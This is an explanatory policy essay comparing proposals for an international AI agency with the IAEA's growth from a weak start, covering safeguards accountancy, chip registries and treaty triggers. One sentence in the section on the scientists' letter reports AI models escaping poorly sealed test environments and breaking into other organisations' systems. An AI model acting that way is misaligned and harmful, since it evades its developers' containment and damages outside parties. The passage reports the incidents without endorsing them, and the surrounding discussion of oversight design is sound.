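# Should an international AI agency start weak and gain verification powers over time? The IAEA as a model

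## The question and the terms it depends on

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is an intergovernmental organisation in Vienna with 182 member states. It helps them use nuclear technology for electricity, medicine and farming, and it inspects civilian nuclear sites to detect whether material is being diverted to weapons. Governments founded the IAEA in 1957 mainly to spread nuclear technology, and for some years it inspected almost nothing. It became the general inspector of civilian nuclear programmes only after 1971, when its governing board approved a model agreement covering all the nuclear material in a state's peaceful activities.

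Some people who want an international agency for artificial intelligence (AI) are encouraged by this history. If an organisation that promoted reactors could go on to inspect them, an AI agency might also begin modestly and gain verification powers later. Verification means checking, by inspection, measurement or data, whether a state or company follows an agreed rule.

Governments could found such an agency in three ways. With a weak start, the agency promotes AI, does research or collects reports, but has no general right to inspect, and any growth in its powers depends on later political decisions. With a strong start, members accept binding limits and inspection from the first day. With a staged start, the agency begins weak, but its founding treaty fixes when and how its powers will increase. A treaty might, for example, open large data centres to inspectors five years after it takes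 effect, or once a set number of states has joined.

In June 1946 the American delegate Bernard Baruch proposed a strong start for nuclear control, an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity in the world and punish violators, with no state able to veto its decisions. The plan failed, as the historian Roehrlich recounts in *Negotiating Verification* (2018). The IAEA started weak in 1957, but its start was not staged. Its founding treaty, the Statute, provided for members to consider a general review at their fifth annual conference but set no timetable for new powers. The IAEA grew by accretion, the gradual addition of powers to an existing body.

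The choice is now a practical one. In September 2026 a contender for the post of UN Secretary-General wanted AI regulated much as nuclear weapons are, according to AFP's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026). IPS Journal's opinion article *Everyone involved, no one in charge* urges the UN to take up a proposal by Finland, Norway and more than 20 other countries for an international agency to oversee frontier AI, the most capable models at a given time, and for mandatory risk assessments before release. About 400 scientists asked in October for a body that would set containment standards and keep a registry of security incidents, according to the news agency Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026). Mandatory assessments that an agency could check would be a much stronger start than a registry alone, which would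 be close to a weak one.

The phrase "IAEA for AI" doesn't make clear which of these a speaker wants. Wasil (2024), in *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?*, found that it generally refers to an institution that sets and monitors safety standards and spreads the benefits of AI worldwide. That describes today's IAEA but not how it developed.

### How the IAEA works

Three organs run the IAEA. All member states sit in the General Conference, which meets once a year, gives each state one vote and approves the budget. The Board of Governors, which has 35 members, makes most of the substantive decisions. The outgoing Board designates the states most advanced in atomic technology, so the main nuclear powers can count on a seat, and the General Conference elects the other members. The Director General, whom the Board appoints for four years with the Conference's approval, heads the staff. Neither the Director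 General nor the staff may take instructions from a government.

Safeguards are the IAEA's system of records, reports and inspections meant to detect diversion of nuclear material to weapons. As Roehrlich points out, the IAEA must negotiate a safeguards agreement with a state before they can start. Joining the IAEA or signing a treaty does not start safeguards automatically.

Safeguards also offer less protection than the word suggests. *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), the IAEA's 1971 model, sets "timely detection" of diversion as the objective, in the hope that the risk of early detection will deter it. An Italian delegate to the committee that drafted the model argued that inspectors could notice a diversion but could not stop one. Inspectors who find a breach report it to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board, which must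 inform the UN Security Council. The IAEA can withdraw its own assistance or suspend a member's privileges, but it relies on the Security Council and individual governments for harsher measures, as Wasil shows from the case of Iran. Verification and enforcement are therefore separate powers, and an AI agency could have one without the other.

### How an inspector checks the books

The IAEA's basic method is accountancy. A state keeps accounts of its nuclear material for each "material balance area", usually a plant or part of one, where operators can measure everything that goes in or out. Inspectors then check those accounts against their own measurements.

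Take a factory that makes reactor fuel (the figures are invented). At the last stocktaking it held 500 kg of uranium. Since then it has received 120 kg, shipped 90 kg as finished fuel and discarded 2 kg as measured waste. The accounts should therefore show:

500 + 120 − 90 − 2 = 528 kg

That figure is the "book inventory". The operator now measures all the uranium on the premises, and the inspector checks a sample of the containers. The operator's total, the "physical inventory", comes to 527.2 kg. Subtracting it from the book inventory leaves 0.8 kg of "material unaccounted for".

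A small gap is normal, because scales and chemical analyses are imprecise and some material sticks in pipes, so the model agreement requires the IAEA to state the gap together with its limits of accuracy. If the measurements are good to within 1 kg, a gap of 0.8 kg is no evidence of theft. If the stocktaking had found only 516 kg, the gap would be 12 kg, well beyond measurement error, and the operator would have to explain it. Inspectors can also compare the factory's shipping records with the customer's records of what arrived, and use seals and cameras to help keep track of material between visits.

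Accountancy can reveal that recorded uranium is missing, but it can't detect uranium that was never recorded, so a state with a secret plant could show perfect accounts at all its declared ones. The method also needs something to count, and some AI proposals would track advanced chips the way the IAEA tracks uranium. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works on the comparison, notes two difficulties with this: chips give off no radiation that would help to locate them, and the release of a trained model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) has no direct nuclear parallel.

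### What "weak" can mean

An agency's strength has at least three measures. Legal authority is what the agency may do, coverage is how many states and sites that authority applies to, and resources are its staff and money. An agency can be strong on one measure and very weak on another, as the IAEA was in 1957.

The IAEA's legal authority was wide. Under Article XII of its Statute, inspectors have "access at all times to all places and data", and to any person whose work involves safeguarded material. But the article applied only to the IAEA's own projects and to cases where the parties asked for safeguards. According to Roehrlich, the Soviet and Indian delegations had made sure that a state could join without accepting any. Safeguards therefore covered almost nothing at first. The first detailed rules, in 1961, covered only research reactors, small power reactors of less than 100 megawatts,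 and material that states voluntarily placed under safeguards. Inspectors made their first visit in 1962, to a research reactor in Norway. As for resources, the founders wanted permanent staff "kept to a minimum", and the budget needed a two-thirds majority.

The 1971 model then greatly expanded the IAEA's coverage, to all nuclear material in all peaceful activities of the non-nuclear-weapon states that had joined the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), but it narrowed the agency's legal authority at each site in some respects. The IAEA could now require only "the minimum amount of information and data" consistent with its duties, and it needed the state's consent to each inspector, where the Statute had required only consultation. People who say that the IAEA "became strong" in 1971 are talking mostly about coverage.

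Even the coverage had a large gap, because the NPT does not oblige the five nuclear-weapon states to accept safeguards on their own programmes. An AI agency with a similar exemption could include nearly every country and still miss most of frontier AI if the exempt states hosted the leading developers.

The IAEA's authority also varies by state. By April 2022, according to the IAEA's *50 years of NPT Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements*, 178 states had comprehensive safeguards agreements. Of these, 132 also had an Additional Protocol, a voluntary supplement introduced in 1997 that gives inspectors wider information and access. Inspectors had less information and access in the other 46 states.

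A proposal that an AI agency should "start weak" is therefore incomplete. It might mean an agency with deep access to a few developers who volunteer, which is roughly what the Statute offered, or one that every country joins but that only collects reports. The first would need more members to become effective, and the second would need new rights, which its members may never have intended to grant. An agency might also be weak because it has too few inspectors, which is easier to fix in principle because it takes a budget vote and no new treaty.

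### Counting the fifteen years

The IAEA is often said to have taken fifteen years to become a general inspectorate. The Statute of the IAEA (1956) entered into force on 29 July 1957. The Board approved the model comprehensive safeguards agreement on 20 April 1971, nearly fourteen years later. Finland signed the first agreement based on it on 11 June 1971, and according to the IAEA that agreement took effect on 9 February 1972. That was fourteen and a half years after the Statute entered into force, which people round up to fifteen.

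Some accounts, including the IAEA's anniversary article, give 1972 as the year the Board approved the model itself. The confusion probably comes from the corrected text, which the IAEA dates to 1 June 1972.

A different starting point changes the count a good deal:

| Starting point | Years to the model (April 1971) | Years to the first agreement in force (February 1972) |
|---|---|---|
| American, British and Canadian declaration on atomic energy, November 1945 | 25.4 | 26.2 |
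| Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech, 8 December 1953 | 17.4 | 18.2 |
| IAEA Statute in force, 29 July 1957 | 13.7 | 14.5 |
| NPT in force, 5 March 1970 | 1.1 | 1.9 |

Each row measures something different. The count from November 1945, when three governments publicly called for "effective, reciprocal, and enforceable safeguards acceptable to all nations", measures how long the world took to get from recognising the danger to general inspection, including the years lost on the Baruch Plan. The count from 1953, when President Eisenhower proposed the agency that became the IAEA in a speech, includes the negotiation of the Statute. Only the count from 1957 measures how long the weak body itself took to acquire wide coverage. The count from 1970 is the shortest and shows how quickly the rules followed once a treaty required them.

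What counts as full verification powers can also change. The Additional Protocol, which the Board adopted in May 1997, almost forty years after the Statute took effect, provided for wider access to information and locations.

How long the IAEA took to gain its verification powers bears directly on one of the common objections to the IAEA model for AI that Hatz lists, that the technology develops faster than institutions can respond. Someone who supports this objection with the figure of fifteen years assumes that an AI agency's delay would be counted from its founding. Someone who thinks the NPT was the decisive event would see a delay of about two years, plus however long governments take to want such a treaty.

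### Two readings of the same history

Supporters and critics of a weak start both appeal to the IAEA's record, and Roehrlich, who worked from the agency's archives, provides evidence that each side can use.

Supporters of a weak start begin with the failure of 1946. The United States asked for a powerful authority, the Soviet Union feared that Americans would dominate it, and the UN commission that debated the plan dissolved in 1951 with nothing agreed. Eisenhower asked for much less. He recommended his agency to the UN because governments could set it up "without the irritations and mutual suspicions" of worldwide inspection. Both superpowers joined. Their scientists had begun discussing inspection methods with each other in 1955, in talks that grew out of his proposal. Inspectors gained practice from 1962, and in 1965 the members unanimously extended the rules to large reactors. When the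 NPT called for an inspectorate, one already existed, and a committee open to every member drafted the comprehensive rules between June 1970 and March 1971. Supporters conclude that demanding general inspection in 1957 would have left the world with no agency.

Critics attribute the IAEA's stronger powers to events outside the agency. The Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 began to change the politics of nuclear weapons. Around 1963, the Soviet Union became a firm supporter of safeguards because it feared a West German bomb and worried about China, which tested its first weapon in 1964. The NPT came out of that period and made inspection compulsory, so the IAEA received its powers from a new treaty rather than growing into them.

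Critics also point to the risks of waiting. A US State Department report in the mid-1950s warned that "Atoms for Peace" would bring nuclear competence to a number of countries sooner, and the physicist Isidor Rabi, who led the American side in the 1955 talks, wanted controls in place before American reactors were built abroad. Even the 1971 rules relied mainly on what states declared and did not direct inspectors to look for secret programmes. It took the crises over Iraq, North Korea and South Africa in the early 1990s to bring about the Additional Protocol, which states may still decline. On this reading, a weak agency gains power only after a crisis, which may come too late.

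## Proposals for an AI agency and the powers each would begin with

People who propose an international AI agency usually describe the powers they want it to end up with, and say much less about how it would acquire them. *International AI Institutions*, from the Institute for Law & AI, sorts the proposals into seven models by function. A more useful comparison with the IAEA looks at what an agency could do on its first day and what would have to happen before it could do more. The proposed starting points range from an office of about 70 people to a ban on training models as large as some that companies have already released. Hardly any of the proposals include a date or an event that would give the agency more powers.

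### Evaluations first, inspections last

Belfield (2024) gives the most detailed plan for a weak start in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. His proposed International AI Agency would have the same three tasks as the IAEA: setting safeguards standards, monitoring and inspecting, and spreading the benefits of the technology. It would track frontier AI through computing power. Training the largest models takes huge data centres and a steady supply of the most advanced chips, which very few companies can make, so Belfield thinks regulators could concentrate on five to ten big developers.

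He lays out five phases:

1. National AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test new models, evaluate the next generation of frontier models. Belfield expected this to happen during 2025.
2. The institutes build up their international network, share data and run tests together. A testing method that they all agree on and all apply at home becomes a standard.
3. Governments use the regular international AI summits to agree which levels of risk call for which precautions, perhaps with the help of a permanent secretariat.
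4. Monitoring begins. Monitors check whether companies have published the safety policies they promised and whether they follow them. They also try out remote cryptographic checks, which can confirm that a company is keeping the rules without revealing what it is computing.
5. Inspectors visit the largest data centres on a trial basis, for example to see whether anyone has tampered with the monitoring features on a random sample of chips.

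National institutes and summits carry out the first three phases, so the agency could start with duties ranging from a secretariat's to a monitor's. Either way, it would have no right to inspect at first.

Belfield argues that an AI agency's safeguards could grow as the IAEA's did, from narrow to extensive and intrusive. He also infers from the long wait for the IAEA's model agreement that inspection of data centres is a long-term goal. He thinks building the institutions he describes may take "years or decades".

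Belfield has a better reason than the IAEA precedent for beginning with evaluations: they would produce evidence about the dangers of AI. Critics of an AI agency say that governments agreed about the danger of nuclear weapons in 1957 but don't agree about the danger of AI. Belfield replies that independent testers could show how far a given model helps someone build a biological weapon or attack a computer network. On this view the weak phase would be useful in itself, because governments might agree to stronger powers after seeing the results.

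None of the five phases has a trigger. Belfield expects the structures already in place to "generate their own internal incentives and pressures" to close loopholes and stop some countries from undercutting others. That is a forecast about how governments will behave, and a treaty could not enforce it.

Instead of a trigger, Belfield proposes an incentive, a Secure Chips Agreement that would accompany the agency. It is modelled on the NPT's rule that members may export nuclear material only to states that accept safeguards. Chip-producing countries would first give each advanced chip a unique identity and keep a registry, which could start with reports from only six companies. They would then trace each chip from owner to owner and build security features into the hardware. In the last phase, they would stop selling large quantities of advanced chips to any state outside the agency. Belfield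 argues that states could not get around this by stockpiling, because each generation of chips is out of date within a few years or even months.

Critics of a weak start say the IAEA got its stronger powers from a second treaty, the NPT, and Belfield plans for a similar treaty in advance. But governments would still have to negotiate it, and he says they don't have to commit to it "any time soon".

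Belfield's plan has two other weak points. He thinks the agency would probably consist of the United States and its allies, without China, because of the general hostility between the two countries, Chinese anger at American chip export controls, and fear of espionage. The IAEA included both superpowers from the beginning. Without China, the AI agency would have a gap in its coverage that no later phase is designed to close, although Belfield suggests that the chip agreement would at least give China a way to get the export controls loosened. The plan also assumes that the best models will keep needing more and more computing power. He concedes that the case for his institutions would be much weaker if better algorithms or training spread over many sites changed that. The longer the five phases last, the more time there is for that to happen.

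Mark Robinson, a science diplomacy adviser at the University of Oxford, wants an even smaller beginning, according to *Why the World Needs an International AI Agency* (2025), a RegulatingAI Podcast press release about an interview with him. The United States and China would first make a bilateral agreement, possibly by 2028, on the use of AI in nuclear command systems. "Once trust is established", this agreement could grow into a UN-backed agency with a director general, a board of governors and around 70 staff, which would build credibility over time.

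Robinson's plan would found the agency once there is trust, but it gives no test for whether that trust exists. The figure of 70 staff does not show whether the agency would have a legal right to enter data centres or could only write reports. As evidence that rivals can cooperate, Robinson cites ITER, the fusion project in which the United States, China and Russia share intellectual property. But he says the ITER agreement took 20 years to negotiate and came to 21 pages.

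Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, proposes starting with companies. Common Dreams' *Facing Up to the Existential Risk of Unaligned AI* describes his essay of September 2026, "We Must Pace the Frontier", as a call for a global slowdown. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026) lists the essay's three steps as outside evaluators who work inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match it. None of this needs an international agency, though the third step might lead to one. The first step resembles the IAEA's Statute of 1957, which gave inspectors deep access wherever someone had volunteered for it, but those who volunteer can also withdraw.

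### Standards, a registry and a method still to be invented

In a letter published in October 2026, about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for more than evaluations but did not propose an inspectorate. They want a body to set containment standards and keep an incident registry. They also want developers to keep new frontier models "air-gapped" (cut off from outside networks) at first and under independent oversight.

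The scientists say organisations that develop or test models with hacking abilities should adopt strict containment standards immediately, while governments work towards a formal regime. The only later step that report mentions for the registry is eventually making it public. Its account of the letter includes no power to inspect and no event that would add one.

Like nuclear accountancy, a registry of this kind can show patterns in what is reported but can't reveal incidents that developers conceal or never notice. The letter followed several cases in which AI models had got out of poorly sealed test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. An agency without inspectors would depend on developers or victims to report the next such case.

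Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr propose that middle powers such as India, Japan, Brazil and the EU members put pressure on AI developers without waiting for the United States or China. According to *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (PYMNTS, 2026), which summarises their commentary, these countries would make access to their combined markets conditional on safety testing before release and on independent audits. They would also share testing facilities and set up common systems for monitoring incidents. More than 30 political leaders have endorsed an international AI agency, and LaForge and Orr want the middle powers to bring a joint agenda to the Geneva AI summit in June 2027. Developers would consent to the conditions by choosing to sell in those markets, so the conditions would not apply to a model that a company uses only internally or that a government builds for itself.

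Another proposal is to found the agency first and have it develop its own inspection method. The blogger cknoll (2026) suggests this in *An IAEA for AI*, an open letter to two authors at Anthropic. The letter is one person's sketch, drafted with the help of an AI model, but it addresses a problem that the more formal proposals neglect. A verification system needs both a method and an institution. cknoll argues that engineers can develop the method fairly quickly, whereas a neutral institution that states will submit to takes about a decade to build. cknoll therefore proposes that governments found the institution now and make commissioning the method its first legal duty.

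The agency cknoll proposes would rely on "attestation", in which chips carry features that let a data centre prove that a training run above a certain size took place, without exposing the model, the data or the design. The agency would be independent of the UN in the way the IAEA is, so that no member of the Security Council could veto its existence. To fund it, cknoll proposes that Anthropic put about a billion dollars into escrow until a set number of other contributors had joined. Any developer that wanted recognition as a legitimate builder of frontier AI would also have to contribute, which would prevent a single donor from dominating.

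The escrow has a trigger that anyone could check, but it releases funds and adds no powers. The IAEA's history gives mixed support for the decade, since the institution was founded fairly quickly but getting most states to submit to general inspection took much longer. cknoll's agency would need both the institution and the states' consent to inspection, because members would have to promise inspectors access before anyone knew what the inspectors would do. States might well refuse, or join but withhold consent to inspection until the method was ready. In the second case, the agency would have started weak, with a research budget.

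### Inspection from the founding

Some designs include inspection from the start. In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari ask what kind of inspectorate an AI treaty would need, leaving aside whether such a treaty is politically possible. They draw on a database at Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre covering 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties concluded between 1959 and 2015.

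They distinguish treaties whose members inspect each other from treaties that use an institution's staff. Two countries can manage to inspect each other. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, for example, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory for thirteen years and watched every truck that left. Bilateral treaties use members' own inspectors 95% of the time. Multilateral treaties use institutional inspectors 47.4% of the time, about ten times the bilateral rate, and the three authors see this as strong precedent for a purpose-built AI inspectorate. The precedent is a little weaker than that, since slightly more than half of multilateral treaties don't use institutional inspectors. The figures also don't measure how well the inspections worked.

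The proposed organisation would have three layers. A monitoring network would collect data on electricity grids, chip exports and cloud computing use, along with any measurements companies volunteered. Inspectors would visit the most important sites routinely, and other sites when the data looked odd or a member state asked. The third layer would be challenge inspections, triggered automatically by anomalies in computing activity so that no government had to make an accusation. Historically, according to the proposal, states have not demanded challenge inspections of a suspect protected by a great power.

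These triggers start inspections but don't expand the agency's powers, because it would have all its legal authority from the first day. The three authors don't specify what the treaty would forbid, so their design gives the agency strong inspection powers from the start but leaves the binding limits to the negotiators. The agency's likely weakness is a lack of resources. They put inspectors' pay at the IAEA and the chemical weapons organisation at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers on frontier AI may earn between $500,000 and $3 million.

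All of this requires states to consent to intrusive checks at the outset, and the consent of the United States and China matters most. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both countries. They add in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026) that the development and release of frontier AI can be constrained in ways that outsiders can verify and audit.

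A small game with invented figures shows how much depends on the first of these claims. Suppose each country gets 4 if both hold back, 1 if both race, 3 if it races alone and 0 if it holds back alone. Holding back is then the best reply to a rival that holds back. But neither country knows for certain what the other will do. If it puts the probability of its rival's restraint at *p*, the average results are:

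- hold back: 4*p*
- race: 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 2*p*

Holding back is better for a country only if *p*, the probability it assigns to the other country holding back, is above one half. Verification can raise *p*, so under these payoffs an agency that inspects from the first day might be enough to keep both countries in the agreement. If the reward for racing alone is 5 instead of 3, racing is worth 1 + 4*p* and holding back is worth only 4*p*, so each country races whatever it believes about the other. Inspection then achieves nothing unless somebody also punishes violations. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, are closer to the first case, since they expect verification to widen the scope for cooperation by giving each country more confidence that the other is keeping its commitments.

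### A ban from the first day

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risk that AI will cause human extinction, has produced the fullest proposal for an agency with strong powers from the start. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues on MIRI's governance team (2025), proposes halting the development of AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks until researchers can make it safe, which might take decades.

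Their limits apply to the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train a model. Nobody could train a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer would need approval and would have to accept monitoring. Below 10²² there would be no controls. The ban would restrict developers immediately, because they have already passed the upper limit. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took roughly 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and Belfield gives 2 × 10²⁵ for OpenAI's GPT-4. People could keep using existing models.

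To enforce the limits, governments would move every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s into monitored facilities. The H100 is a widely used Nvidia AI chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Inspectors would have continuous physical access at first. The agreement would also prohibit research that makes general AI models more capable. If a state broke the rules, the others could respond with sanctions and, as a last resort, military strikes.

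Unlike the weak-start proposals, the chip plan has a timetable for registering clusters by size. The deadlines depend roughly on how fast a cluster could break the ban. One H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 10,000 of them would reach 10²⁴ operations in 100,000 seconds, a little over a day.

| Size of cluster, in H100 chips or equivalent | Days needed to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Deadline for registration |
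|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.1 | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 1.2 | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 11.7 | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 | Day 100 |
| 16 | 731 | Year 2 |

The largest clusters could finish a forbidden training run in less than three hours, so any deadline after the agreement takes effect would be too late. Scher and colleagues therefore want national authorities to locate clusters of more than 1,000 chips before it takes effect. In the terms used for the IAEA, the agency would have full legal authority on the first day, and its coverage would grow on a fixed schedule over about two years.

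The team gives several reasons for not waiting. Nobody can reliably predict at what point a model will become dangerous, so a limit set later might come too late. Once a dangerous model exists, controlling training is no longer enough, and inspectors would also have to control the everyday running of models, which is more intrusive. Chips are spreading and becoming harder to track. The team thinks large secret state facilities probably don't exist yet, but governments may build them as they come to see what is at stake.

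Another reason is algorithmic progress. The team cites an estimate that the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. To keep the same control over capabilities, an agency would have to monitor clusters a third as large every year. After three years, work that had needed 16 chips would fit on one. The agency would then have to monitor personal computers, which the team regards as perhaps impossible and certainly undesirable. This is the most specific argument in any of the proposals against copying the IAEA's pace, and it depends on a historical trend continuing. The team also wants to restrict research because limits on chips alone would become less effective each year.

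Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* rejects the weaker measures of pre-release testing and export controls for a related reason. It argues that they treat AI as a dangerous tool, while a superintelligent system would pursue its own objectives.

Even MIRI's team allows for a gradual route. It admits that the political will for its agreement did not exist in 2025, and an appendix sketches how the United States and China might get there. They would begin with a joint declaration, including a promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and would start tracking chips. They would then make annual confidential disclosures about powerful systems and give advance notice of large training runs. Next they would negotiate the limits and test the verification methods together before the full agreement took effect. The team calls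 this a hypothetical scenario, not a recommendation. Each step would come "as political will increases", which, like Robinson's trust, is not a definite trigger.

The team is more specific about how the agency's powers might end. It suggests that governments could lift the restrictions once researchers had a years-long record of solving AI safety problems and there was agreement that their methods worked on superintelligence.

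Under the agreement, changes would need the consensus of an Executive Council whose first members are the United States and China. The team presents this as protection against pressure to relax the rules, but it would also let either country block stricter ones. Technical definitions would be easier to change, because the agency's staff could revise them unless the Council objected.

A related text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, appears on the website If Anyone Builds It and accompanies a 2025 book that argues for a halt. It proposes a 15-seat council, with five seats for the permanent members of the UN Security Council, that would decide most matters by majority, with no vetoes. In an emergency, the director general could tighten the training limits immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it. Members would have 120 days to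 bring their chips under monitoring. Such an agency could adapt much faster than one that needs agreement between Washington and Beijing, but both would have to accept being outvoted, as states would have under Baruch's 1946 plan.

The If Anyone Builds It draft treaty rejects smaller first steps on the grounds that the situation is already out of hand and unlikely to become much clearer in time. According to one of its notes, the NPT could rely on an existing agency, whereas this treaty has to create one. Someone who favours a weak start would reply that this is a good reason to found an agency now, even one with little to do.

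### First-day powers, triggers and consent

No proposal here is a staged start in the full sense. The only calendars belong to the two drafts that begin strong.

| Proposal | First-day powers | Final powers | Trigger for more | Who must consent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belfield | Standards or light monitoring, depending on when governments found it | Inspection of data centres, with chips withheld from non-members | None; pressure from existing structures | United States and allies, including chip producers |
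| Robinson | None specified; about 70 staff | None specified | Trust between the United States and China, for the founding itself | United States and China, then other states |
| 400 scientists | Containment standards, incident registry | A formal oversight regime | None reported | Governments; developers in the meantime |
| cknoll | Commissioning a verification method | Proof of large training runs, inspection rights | Completion of the method; an escrow condition for funds | Member states and contributing developers |
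| Andersson Sundén and colleagues | Remote monitoring, routine and challenge inspections | The same | No stages; anomalies trigger inspections only | All treaty members |
| Scher and colleagues | Training ban, chip monitoring, research limits | The same, with coverage down to clusters of 16 chips | Fixed dates from day 1 to year 2 | United States and China, then nearly all states |
| If Anyone Builds It | Training ban, chip monitoring, research limits | The same, with limits the agency can adjust | 120 days for chips; majority vote for later changes | Treaty members, then a council majority |

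## The documentary record: what the IAEA could inspect from 1957 to 1972

Between 1957 and 1972, the IAEA's Board of Governors wrote and revised the rules for applying safeguards, and governments decided, one agreement at a time, which sites those rules would cover. The members did not amend the safeguards articles of the IAEA's Statute during this period.

Fischer's *History of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1997) gives most of the votes and counts cited here. Fischer helped negotiate the Statute and then worked on the IAEA's external relations until 1981, so he writes as an insider. The IAEA's own documents mostly support his account, though they occasionally differ on dates.

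The Tokai-1 reactor shows what each step meant at a real site. Britain sold it to Japan, and construction began in March 1961. It was to produce 585 megawatts of heat, or "megawatts thermal", the unit used in the safeguards rules. A power station turns roughly a third of its heat into electricity. Inspectors care about reactors because some of the uranium in the fuel turns into plutonium, which a state can extract and use in a bomb.

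### 1957: full rights and no sites

Article II of the Statute requires the IAEA to ensure, "so far as it is able", that its assistance does not further any military purpose. Article III.A.5 then lets it apply safeguards in three situations:

- to anything the IAEA itself supplies or supervises;
- to a deal between two or more states, if the parties ask;
- to any of a state's own nuclear activities, if that state asks.

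Article XII lists what the IAEA may do once one of these applies. It can send inspectors, who have access at all times to places, data and people. It can examine a reactor's design and refuse to approve it, and it can demand operating records. A state needs the IAEA's approval for the method it uses to process spent fuel, and the IAEA can require it to deposit any plutonium it does not need for agreed peaceful uses. If a state breaks the rules and does not correct the violation, the Board can call for the return of materials.

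All these rights depended on a state's request. A state that wanted an IAEA project had to promise, under Article XI, to accept safeguards on it. The drafters assumed that states would come to the IAEA for scarce nuclear fuel and accept inspection in return. But by 1957 there was a glut of nuclear material, and buyers could get it directly from the United States under American inspection. Fischer writes in *Looking back* (1987) that the IAEA then had "no safeguards and nothing to safeguard". Its inspectors had no right to enter any reactor.

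The third situation in Article III.A.5 already allowed a state to ask for safeguards on its whole nuclear programme. When the IAEA later made agreements under the NPT, it cited Article III of the Statute as its authority. General inspection therefore never required an amendment, which would have needed a two-thirds vote of the General Conference and then acceptance by two-thirds of all members. The drafters of an AI treaty could include a similar clause even if the agency did no inspections at first. This would avoid a later renegotiation, but the clause would not give states a reason to request inspections.

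The IAEA's safeguards resources were as limited as its coverage. The commission that prepared the agency's first programme planned a safeguards division with eight professional staff and an inspection unit with four. In June 1958 India, with Soviet backing, proposed postponing the division, but the Board rejected the idea by 17 votes to 6. A month later the Director General, Sterling Cole, appointed a Canadian physicist, Roger Smith, as the division's director and first member.

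### Uranium for Japan, 1959

Canada and Japan wanted to break the Board's deadlock over safeguards. Canada offered three tons of natural uranium, for a total of one dollar, for Japan's JRR-3 research reactor, and the two governments arranged the supply through the IAEA so that safeguards would apply. In January 1959, after several days of argument, the Board approved safeguards for this one reactor and its fuel by 16 votes to 2, with 4 abstentions. The Soviet Union, India, Indonesia and the United Arab Republic (Egypt) were among those who called the safeguards excessive and unnecessary.

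The IAEA now had one site under safeguards, with the consent of the supplier, the recipient and a majority of the Board. It had no general rules, so it would have to repeat the debate for every shipment. Fischer (2007) notes that supporters of a standard system cited the length of the debate over one small reactor as evidence that the IAEA needed such a system.

The staff drafted general rules in May 1959. After several rounds of revision, the Board gave the work to a group of experts from seven countries, including the Soviet Union, India and the United States, led by Gunnar Randers of Norway. In the group's paper, Britain recorded its objection that the draft still left too many questions to be settled case by case, which would overburden the Board.

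### The vote of September 1960

The Board provisionally approved the experts' rules in April 1960 and sent them to the General Conference "for appropriate action", without making clear whether it wanted approval or only comments. After a heated debate, the Conference voted 43 to 19, with 2 abstentions, to take note of them. It asked the Board to consider the delegates' views before putting the rules into effect.

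The IAEA (1960) lists all 43 countries that supported the rules but only 18 of the 19 that opposed them. The missing one is almost certainly the Soviet Union, since Fischer describes it as an opponent of the rules and all its allies at the Conference voted against them. If so, the opponents were eight Soviet-bloc delegations and eleven others, most of them Asian or African: Afghanistan, Burma, Ceylon, Cuba, Ghana, India, Indonesia, Iraq, Morocco, the United Arab Republic and Yugoslavia. Ethiopia and Tunisia abstained.

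The split only partly followed wealth. Pakistan, Iran, Thailand, the Philippines and most Latin American delegations voted in favour, along with the United States and Western Europe. Some supporters were also volunteering for inspection. During the session Brazil, Denmark, Japan, New Zealand, Norway, Portugal, Thailand and South Vietnam announced they were negotiating with Washington to have the IAEA take over safeguards in their American agreements. The United States offered four of its own reactors for a trial period.

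The majority could adopt the rules over 19 objections because adopting them bound no government, which also meant that it added no sites for the IAEA to inspect. A government that voted against the rules could avoid them by never asking for safeguards, although some suppliers might then refuse to sell to it.

### The rules of 1961

The IAEA's Board gave final approval to the rules in *The Agency's Safeguards* (1961) on 31 January 1961. They covered only small research facilities and reactors producing less than 100 megawatts of heat, and they exempted mines and ore-processing plants. They became legally binding on a state only when it signed an agreement that included them. Fischer quotes a critic who called the text "one of the most convoluted pieces of verbal expression in history".

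Small quantities were also exempt, and the Board had loosened one of the limits since the Conference. The 1960 draft exempted a country with no more than 2 tons of natural uranium in peaceful use, and the final text raised the limit to 10 tons. If Japan had no other uranium to count, Canada's 3 tons for Japan would have exceeded the 1960 limit but not the final one.

For enriched uranium, which contains a larger share of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, the limit was 200 grams of fully enriched material or an equivalent amount of a weaker grade. The rules gave a formula for the equivalent, where *e* is the enrichment as a fraction:

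exempt amount in kilograms = 0.2 ÷ *e*²

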